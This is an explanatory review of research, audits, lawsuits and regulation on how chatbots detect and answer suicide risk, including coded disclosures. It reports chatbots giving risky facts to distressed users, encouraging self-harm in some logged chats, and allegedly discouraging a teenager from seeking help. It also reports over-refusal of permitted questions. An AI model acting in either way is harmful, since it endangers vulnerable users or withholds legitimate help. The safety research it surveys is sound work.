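GPT-4 was told that each message came from a person with suicidal tendencies, which gave it an advantage over the models it judged. On a sample of 40 replies, its decisions about suitability still agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (kappas of 0.71 and 0.80), and better than the raters agreed with each other (0.51). Both raters thought that all the original messages in the sample implied suicidal thoughts, though some messages come close to stating them. In one, a writer overwhelmed by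 debt thinks about "how nice it would be to just stop" but denies meaning anything drastic.

All eight models are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The large differences between models are more informative. They suggest much of the failure came from how companies trained particular models, and that better training could reduce it.

### A factual question after bad news

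A chatbot can also miss a risk by answering a question too literally. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, wrote ten short prompts, two for each of five psychiatric symptoms. In one of the two prompts about suicidal thoughts, a person mentions losing their job and then asks a factual question. The question is ordinary by itself, but the answer could endanger someone who is suicidal. The researchers counted a reply as a failure if it supplied the facts.

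The models responded appropriately to the prompts about suicidal thoughts only around 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, but that figure covers all ten prompts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers also helped the models by giving them a summary of clinical guidelines that included a rule against enabling suicidal thoughts. In some trials, they inserted the prompts into transcripts of real therapy sessions, which improved the replies slightly.

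In one reply, GPT-4o expressed sympathy and suggested contacting a mental health professional, then answered the question as if it were unrelated to the distress. The largest Llama model also supplied the facts, but the smaller Llama 3.1 models didn't. Two of five chatbots that the public could use for therapy answered literally, including one from a platform that specialises in therapy.

Some people who lose a job and ask that question are only curious. But a chatbot doesn't need to be sure that someone is suicidal before it holds back the facts and asks how they are. Withholding the facts from a curious person would be a minor nuisance compared with the danger they could pose to a suicidal one.

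The experiment can't establish whether the models that passed had connected the bad news to the risky question. A model that refused to answer the question for anybody would get full marks without inferring anything. A better test would use four versions of the prompt, with or without the bad news and with either the risky question or a harmless one. If only the combination of bad news and the risky question changed the reply, the model would be using both pieces of information.

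### Questions that clinicians rated for risk

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested single questions about suicide without information about the asker. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), experts sorted 30 questions by risk, and the researchers put each one 100 times to ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, producing 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three ever answered a very-high-risk one. Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the refused questions included requests for specific how-to guidance.

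Between those extremes, the chatbots didn't distinguish meaningfully between levels of risk. HealthDay reports that the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions were not statistically different from the odds for very-low-risk ones. The choice of chatbot mattered more. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

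These ratings describe the question rather than the person asking it. A student writing an essay and a person in danger might both ask a low-risk question about suicide, and under the test, both should get the same reply. A direct answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who asks a sensible question about treatment and gets a refusal may not ask again. The study is therefore better evidence about which subjects chatbots will discuss than about whether they can infer a person's state of mind.

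Lauderdale and colleagues found that three models rated the most acute cases among veterans too low and the least acute too high, compared with mental health professionals. Those errors don't fit the review's claim that this study and three others show a consistent pattern, in which chatbots do adequately at the extremes of risk and fail in the middle. In the same study, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however acute the case.

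### Conversations with simulated users

People may reveal their state of mind gradually, so a single prompt can't test whether a chatbot would notice. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses one language model to play a user and another to judge how a chatbot responds. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an early version against human clinicians.

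Clinicians wrote ten profiles of adult users with different levels of suicide risk. Each profile also had a low, moderate or high level of disclosure, which set how openly the user would talk about suicidal thoughts. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 took turns playing these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each conversation stopped after at most 20 turns or 4,000 words.

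Three of six clinicians independently rated each conversation on five points:

- whether the chatbot detected possible risk
- whether it confirmed the risk by asking directly
- whether it guided the user to human care
- whether it was supportive
- whether it kept to the limits of what an AI should do

They rated each point as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The automated judge used the same form.

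Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77. GPT-4o, as the judge, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, and three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. By this measure, an automated judge agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with one another.

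The remaining disagreements could still matter, because when two clinicians disagreed, they most often split between best practice and high potential for harm. The four judges missed 15% to 23% of the ratings in which most clinicians saw potential harm. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the form together, so outsiders might agree less. The researchers also work for the company and own shares in it.

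The simulated users are the bigger problem for testing unstated risk, because telling a language model to be guarded evidently had little effect on how guarded it seemed. When clinicians read the conversations, their rating of how openly the user spoke matched the profile only 36.5% of the time. Random guessing among three equally common levels would match about 33% of the time. Bentley and colleagues point out that 78% of the mismatches were by only one level, but chance alone would produce about 73%, given how often the clinicians chose each rating.

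The clinicians still rated disclosure as low 27% of the time, so the collection contains some indirect conversations. The judge and the clinicians appeared to agree less about users who were less open, though these groups were small. An automated test would be most useful for these users, because they are the hardest for a chatbot to assess.

The simulated users' level of risk was closer to the plan, matching the profile in 72% of ratings. When it didn't match, clinicians nearly always rated the risk lower than the profile specified. The models may have played their parts badly, or a guarded person's words may not reveal their risk, even to a professional who reads the whole conversation. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because a simulated user has no state of mind to check. Clinicians also found the users' communication style only somewhat realistic and complained of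 repetition. The researchers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they've already said.

### When a model is told to judge intent

A company might try to help a model infer unstated risk by telling it to ignore alarming words and judge the writer's intent. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested whether models follow that kind of instruction. Four models received the same texts with three separate instructions: flag offensive or sensitive wording, flag a harmful intention, and flag practical guidance that someone could copy.

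In this study, "intention" means that the author favours or encourages harm, not that they intend to end their life. The experiment therefore tests a skill related to, but different from, inferring suicide risk. The table gives the results for the X-Sensitive collection, only part of which is about self-harm.

| Model | Recall, wording | Accuracy, wording | Recall, intention | Accuracy, intention |
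|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Gemini missed 70% of harmful intentions but still had an accuracy of 0.93, because such intentions were rare. It made errors on only 7% of all posts, so at most about one post in ten can have had a harmful intention. A model that never flagged anything would have been right at least about 90% of the time.

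The instruction changed the verdicts. Gemini became too reluctant to flag posts. If it had kept reacting to sensitive words, it would have raised many false alarms about intention, and its accuracy would have been much lower. Llama and Qwen caught two thirds of the harmful intentions, but their accuracy implies that they also wrongly flagged more than a fifth of all posts.

Performance depended heavily on the texts. On a collection of examples from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 caught 90% of harmful intentions and Gemini caught 80%. Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels, which came from another model. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as approval of harm and neutral reporting, and fixed rules turned the scores into labels. For OpenAI's collection, the labels for intention agreed with the original human labels 75% of the time, though some disagreement was to be expected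 because the human labels covered several kinds of harm at once.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's verdicts on the same text under two instructions. This check is useful because a model can do fairly well on each instruction separately while giving the same answer to both. The clearest failures involved the instructions on intention and practical guidance. The models often gave the same verdict for both when only one should have led to a flag.

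The same method would work for self-harm. Researchers could ask a model whether a text contains alarming language, and then whether its writer may be at risk. The answers should be yes and then no for a novelist's death scene, but no and then "possibly" for the message about the dog. If the model gave the same answer to both questions each time, it would still be classifying texts by their wording.

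### Telling the model that the writer is suicidal

Better inference would help users only if chatbots responded well to what they inferred. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) told eight models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so the models didn't need to infer it. They compared this with giving the models a response protocol written with clinicians, both the protocol and the information about risk, or neither.

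Without any help, some models refused to engage with people who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of messages, depending on the collection, but most of the eight models rarely refused. A more common failing was replying without taking the disclosure into account. Telling the models about the suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but didn't reliably make their replies safer. The clinicians' protocol reduced both refusals and unsafe replies.

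This complicates the conclusion that Li and colleagues drew from their hint. Recognising the risk may be necessary, but a model that has been told about it can still respond badly, so a company that improved only its detector might see little benefit.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that people often express suicidal thoughts implicitly or in ways that depend on context. But their test messages come from a Reddit crisis forum or from collections of posts that annotators had already labelled as self-harm. These sources favour messages that a reader can recognise, and probably leave out people who never came close to stating the risk and wrote somewhere unrelated to suicide. The synthetic texts of Li and colleagues fill part of that gap, but nobody knows how closely they resemble what people at risk say when they avoid the subject.

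### Asking the person

Perhaps no model could infer unstated risk well, because the text often doesn't contain enough information to tell who is at risk. Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the message about the dog and nothing else, and 20 of them are thinking about suicide. Any detector that sees only the message, however intelligent, must give all 1,000 the same score, so it will either miss the 20 or raise 980 false alarms.

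Clinicians have far more information and still can't predict suicide attempts with confidence. *Machine learning models boost clinicians' ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes research on 89,957 patients whom clinicians had assessed at 12 Boston-area hospitals. According to the headline, machine learning improved the predictions, so the clinicians' own assessments had left room for improvement even though they had met the patients and could question them.

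This objection is convincing against any company that claims to predict attempts from chat messages, but less so against a system that tries to find out whether someone is having suicidal thoughts now. Even the person concerned can't be certain about a future attempt, but people generally know what they are thinking about, and a chatbot can ask them.

A question adds information that the original message lacked. Suppose the chatbot asks all 1,000 people whether they are thinking about suicide, and 15 of the 20 at risk say yes. Another 10 people say yes because they are joking or have misunderstood. Of the 25 people who said yes, 15 are at risk, so precision rises from 2% to 60%, though the system still misses the five at-risk people who said no. These numbers are invented, but they show how a question could help distinguish people at risk when a better reading of the same message could not.

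Clinicians ordinarily ask about suicide risk directly. The Columbia scale consists of direct questions, and the protocol that Goel and colleagues tested includes direct checks on the person's safety. Under VERA-MH, best practice is to ask at least one clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk. Its form treats questions that invite a "no" as potentially harmful, and "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" would be one.

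Chatbots in the VERA-MH conversations often failed to confirm whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The GPT-4o judge gave 98 ratings of high potential for harm, and 45 of them, one for every two conversations, were for this failure. The other 53 concerned guidance to human care and the limits of AI, so none were for completely missing the signs of risk. The chatbots were much better at noticing a possible problem than at finding out whether it was real, though many of the users in these conversations were fairly open.

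Some people will deny having suicidal thoughts when asked, perhaps out of shame or fear of the same consequences that lead others to avoid the plain words. Asking also can't confirm that someone who wants dangerous information is a novelist, because anyone can claim to be one. In that case the chatbot has to decide what would be safe to tell a stranger, whatever they say.

A chatbot that can ask about suicide still has to infer when something may be wrong. Asking after every complaint about homework would be tiresome, and VERA-MH penalizes unnecessary safety questions. But the chatbot needs much less evidence to ask a question than to raise an alarm. Researchers would need live conversations, rather than simulated users, to learn how often real people would answer honestly.

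A classifier that runs alongside a chatbot can't question the user, but it could prompt the chatbot to do so. A user can answer a mistaken question in a few seconds, so a company could set a far lower threshold for asking than for contacting a parent. The chatbot might then respond to the message about the dog by saying that it sounds like a lot of goodbyes and asking whether the writer is moving away or thinking about suicide.

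## What audits and individual cases show about deployed chatbots

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The study used real conversations because simulated users can't show how real people talk about suicide with a chatbot, or how often the chatbot detects such talk. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and a fifth received research funding from it.

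### Two layers of protection

Ash's main safeguard is the conversational model itself. Slingshot trained it on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then on examples annotated by experts. When the model detects a serious risk, it should give the user crisis resources such as the 988 Lifeline.

A separate two-step classifier checks what the user writes. An encoder flags anything that might be relevant, then a slower language model reviews those flags to remove false alarms. If the model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. Slingshot trained this system on real usage data instead of examples invented by developers, which should reduce distribution shift.

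The classifier has no access to the conversational model's replies or internal state, so the two layers can make different mistakes. Ash may respond well to a message the classifier missed. If a user calmly describes a suicidal period from years ago, the classifier may show a banner while Ash continues the conversation.

### What the audit counted

Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They used a prompted language model to check each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with background from the user's earlier sessions. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had not.

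In September, a conversation went to the clinicians if at least one of four readings flagged it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so in December the researchers required three flags.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the classifier, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
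| Clinicians found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Ash had given none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved nonsuicidal self-injury. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation near the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but didn't mention a helpline. In the third, Ash calmed an urge to self-harm without offering resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. The abbreviation may explain the first failure, but in the other two Ash apparently detected the risk and still didn't give a helpline.

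### How much the classifier caught

If every conversation the classifier flagged was actually risky, it caught 300 of 345 risky conversations in September (87% recall) and 156 of 191 in December (82%). Between those months, the researchers changed the rule for which conversations the clinicians reviewed, so the drop doesn't show that the classifier got worse.

Both percentages are rough, mainly because the clinicians didn't review the conversations the classifier had flagged, some of which were probably false alarms. If half were, recall would be 77% in September and 69% in December.

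Another part of the audit suggests recall may have been even lower. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's or the classifier's decisions, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). At that rate, the full 20,000 would contain about 200 risky conversations. Counting every classifier flag as real gives 536, which is hard to reconcile with the random sample. If the true number was about 200 and the classifier missed 80, its recall was about 60%.

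Six cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of risky conversations could plausibly have been as high as 2.2%, which would put recall just above 80%. But the 80 known misses include only conversations that the judge flagged. If the judge overlooked others that the classifier also missed, recall was lower than these estimates.

### How far to trust the 77 out of 80

Stamatis and colleagues report an overall failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those conversations, so Ash had no risk to respond to in them. A more useful figure is 3.75%, or three of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, which is still a good result for the conversational model.

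The random sample provides only limited evidence that Ash responds reliably to risk. Ash gave crisis resources in all six risky conversations, and the researchers calculate that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved risk, so an overall failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed in half of the risky ones. Six successes out of six make a rate that high unlikely, but they don't rule out a serious problem. If Ash failed in a third of risky conversations, it would still have about a 9% chance of succeeding in all six.

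The audit also shows the conversational model making up for the classifier's misses, but not how often the classifier makes up for the model's. Nobody reviewed the 456 conversations that the classifier caught, so we don't know whether the model would have handled them well by itself. Depending on the answer, the classifier may have added little or protected many people.

Offering a helpline is also a limited measure of safety, because a chatbot that gave the number to everyone would always pass. The audit doesn't report how often Ash gave it to people who weren't at risk. Ash seems very cautious. In a separate test with the 30 questions that McBain and colleagues used, it directly answered only 5% of the lowest-risk ones, such as requests for national statistics, while GPT-5 answered all of them.

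The judge's instructions probably excluded some of the subtlest disclosures. The judge was told that a needless flag can distress users and damage their trust, and that a passing wish not to wake up generally justified a flag only alongside other worrying signs. This rule may be sensible for deciding when to interrupt someone, but it makes the audit less informative about passive ideation.

Ash's users had also chosen a chatbot designed for mental health conversations, so they expected to talk about distress. A general chatbot has to detect the same remark in conversations that may also cover recipes and homework. Outsiders can't check the clinicians' judgments either, because the transcripts are private.

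### A private code of shapes and colours

In one conversation in the audit, a user told Ash about a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours stood for levels of risk. Later, the user referred only to the shapes and colours. The classifier didn't flag those messages because nothing in them openly mentioned suicide or self-harm, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources.

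A detector needed the user's earlier explanation to catch this code, as in the invented example of "it's raining". No word list could have caught it, and neither could a better classifier that saw only the later messages.

The user had explained the code to Ash, so they evidently weren't trying to hide anything from it. The code may even have made disclosure easier and more exact, since a colour could convey how serious things were without the user having to find the words. A company that treated every code as evasion would misunderstand this user and might discourage them from using theirs.

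The case also shows a weakness in how Ash's layers work together. Only the classifier can trigger the banner and the closer monitoring, so neither was triggered when the conversational model recognized the coded language. Slingshot could let the conversational model raise alerts too, but the company would then have to deal with that model's false alarms.

One case proves that this kind of failure happens in real use and that a model with the right context can avoid it, but it can't show how often either happens. Stamatis and colleagues chose the case to illustrate how indirectly people talk about risk, so it may be an unusually clear success. They don't say how much time passed between the explanation and the coded messages. If the user had started a new conversation and Ash had no record of the old one, Ash might have missed the code too. It would also have had much less to go on if the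 user had agreed on the code with a friend and never explained it to Ash.

### How many people use coded language with chatbots

Nobody knows what share of suicidal disclosures to chatbots is coded, and the best-known estimate covers only explicit ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies this share by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people.

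That total leaves out people who only hint at a plan and many with passive ideation, even if they describe it plainly. Suppose it includes exactly the people who state a plan or intent openly. If a quarter of the people at that level of risk use only coded language, the full number is 1.6 million a week. If half do, it is 2.4 million.

OpenAI's broader estimate for messages is that 0.05% contain explicit *or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. But we can't get the implicit share by comparing the two estimates, because one counts people and the other messages, and the message estimate also covers milder thoughts. OpenAI would need to publish separate figures for explicit and implicit messages.

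Even then, the implicit figure would include only the hints that OpenAI's system recognised. The figures could also be too high, since OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more true cases.

The estimates date from October 2025, and ChatGPT has grown since then. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports more than a billion monthly users. Multiplying a billion by 0.15% to get 1.5 million would apply a weekly share to a monthly total and assume that newer users are as likely to disclose suicidal thoughts as users were in 2025.

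Research on chat logs has a similar gap. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model searched the logs for 28 features, including suicidal or self-harming intent. For that feature, it was told to include only explicit statements about the present or future.

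The model flagged 81 messages, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them. They evidently counted some familiar indirect phrases, since one example is a message from someone who no longer wanted to be here. But the final count couldn't include messages the model hadn't flagged. The researchers accepted only its most confident matches, and it had just three earlier messages for context, so it would probably have missed a code that the user had explained further back. Moore and colleagues warn that people may use many euphemisms for suicide and recommend caution about any prevalence figure from a language model.

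To estimate what share of risky conversations use coded language, clinicians would have to read a random sample of whole conversations and record how each person expressed the risk. The Ash audit came close with its 600 random conversations, but it doesn't report how many of the six risky ones used coded language. At that rate, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100 risky ones.

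### When people say it plainly

Some people may speak more openly to a chatbot than to anyone they know. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29. She had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. One case can't establish a pattern, but it fits the idea that people have fewer reasons to use coded language in a private chat.

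A chatbot can respond badly even when a person speaks plainly and there is nothing to decode. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings after about two thirds of the confirmed suicidal or self-harm messages. It discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help after only 56% of them. In about 10% of cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

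The last figure is uncertain because a language model also labelled the chatbot's replies. When researchers checked ten messages it had labelled as facilitating self-harm, a majority of the researchers agreed with the label for only three. The true rate after suicidal messages may therefore be well below 10%, although even a few such replies would be very serious. The participants had come forward because chatbots had harmed them, and most of the chats with a known model used GPT-4o, so the results don't describe ordinary users or current models.

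Still, the gap between recognising and responding affects where a company should focus its effort. Suppose a detector catches 85 of 100 people at risk, and the chatbot responds properly to 56% of those caught. About 48 people get a proper response. Catching 95 people instead of 85 would add five or six to that number, while responding properly to 90% of the original 85 would add about 29.

### What two lawsuits allege

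Two of the best-known court cases, each over the death of a teenager, involve different kinds of failure. The descriptions below come from the families' allegations, not from court findings.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. According to her complaint, in his last exchange he wrote about coming home to the character, and the chatbot urged him to. If he meant his death, he was using a euphemism made entirely of ordinary words, so a keyword filter would have had nothing to match. Within the role-play, the chatbot's reply made sense as an answer to the literal words.

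But the complaint also alleges that he had earlier told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in plain language. If the allegations are right, the company had a chance to act before he used a euphemism, and a system that kept track of his earlier statements should have treated the later message differently. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI has since announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18, a restriction that doesn't depend on detecting risk.

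*Raine v. OpenAI* involves a clearer allegation of failure to act. Matt and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot gave him harmful information and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations* reports that the system flagged multiple messages for self-harm but failed to intervene.

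If that is true, the detector worked at least some of the time, and better decoding wouldn't have fixed the main problem. But a flag may mean only that a classifier recorded a high score. A person may never have seen the message, and OpenAI may not have connected the score to any response. "Failed to intervene" is also ambiguous, since a chatbot can mention a helpline in its reply while the conversation continues and nobody else learns of the danger.

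Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. This is compatible with the Raines' allegation, because a classifier could have scored messages automatically while no investigator was looking for people at risk.

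Human review doesn't solve the problem if there are too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. A more sensitive detector would give such a team even more to read. The Ash researchers had the same problem on a small scale when their September rule overwhelmed the clinicians.

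### What OpenAI has changed

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make better at recognising and responding to risk. On a set of over 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version responded as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics in the review, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

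OpenAI also estimates that ChatGPT's failures to respond properly about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in actual use. The estimate covers only conversations that OpenAI detects as relevant, so a poor reply won't count as a failure if the person's wording hides the risk from the detector. The measured failure rate could therefore fall without any benefit to people who use coded language.

Another safeguard sends sensitive conversations to a safer model. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that does this in real time, alongside classifiers for text, images and audio. The router has to detect that a conversation is sensitive, so it could miss a coded message too. Improving the ordinary model protects people in conversations the router misses.

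In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations. It also said it was researching how to respond when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. By May 2026, it had introduced the safety summaries that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next.

In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. It also chose difficult scenarios, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday use.

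Safety summaries could help with private codes. If a user explained a system of shapes and colours one evening and mentioned only a colour the next day, a summary might preserve the colour's meaning. But the model that writes the summary would have to identify the explanation as relevant, and OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake about the colour's meaning could make the next conversation less safe.

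When ChatGPT recognises a risk of self-harm, it responds mostly within the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that ChatGPT offers local crisis resources, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. OpenAI may also remove access to its services for users who may be planning violence. Removing a suicidal user's access could cut them off from the only place where they have talked about their suicidal thoughts.

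This usually leaves the next step to the user, although OpenAI's reviewers can decide to notify an adult's trusted contact, or a teenager's parent if their accounts are linked. The arrangement protects privacy and gives people less reason to hide what they mean. But OpenAI can then detect a disclosure and respond as it intended without anyone outside the conversation knowing.

### What California's law requires

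Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots to measure users' suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based" methods and to direct anyone who discloses such thoughts to crisis help. Krishnan and colleagues note that the companies must also report to the state every year from July 2027.

A company can meet the referral requirement, the simplest form of action, with a banner or a sentence in the chatbot's reply. Measurement is harder to define because the phrase "evidence-based" sets no minimum recall and doesn't specify whether a method has to work on coded language. A company could cite good results on plainly worded posts even if its detector missed most indirect disclosures.

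Krishnan and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no flag isn't enough, and the Columbia scale is an obvious basis for measuring degrees of risk. But the scale is an interview, so a company that used its levels to rate messages without asking any questions would need separate evidence that this works. A chatbot that asked the questions itself would be closer to the original interview.

The annual reports could give the public better information than companies have offered. But a count of referrals would be easy to misread, because it would also fall if users switched to words the detector missed. Regulators could guard against this by asking companies for the detector's recall on a random sample of conversations that clinicians had read in full, with separate results for plain and coded disclosures.
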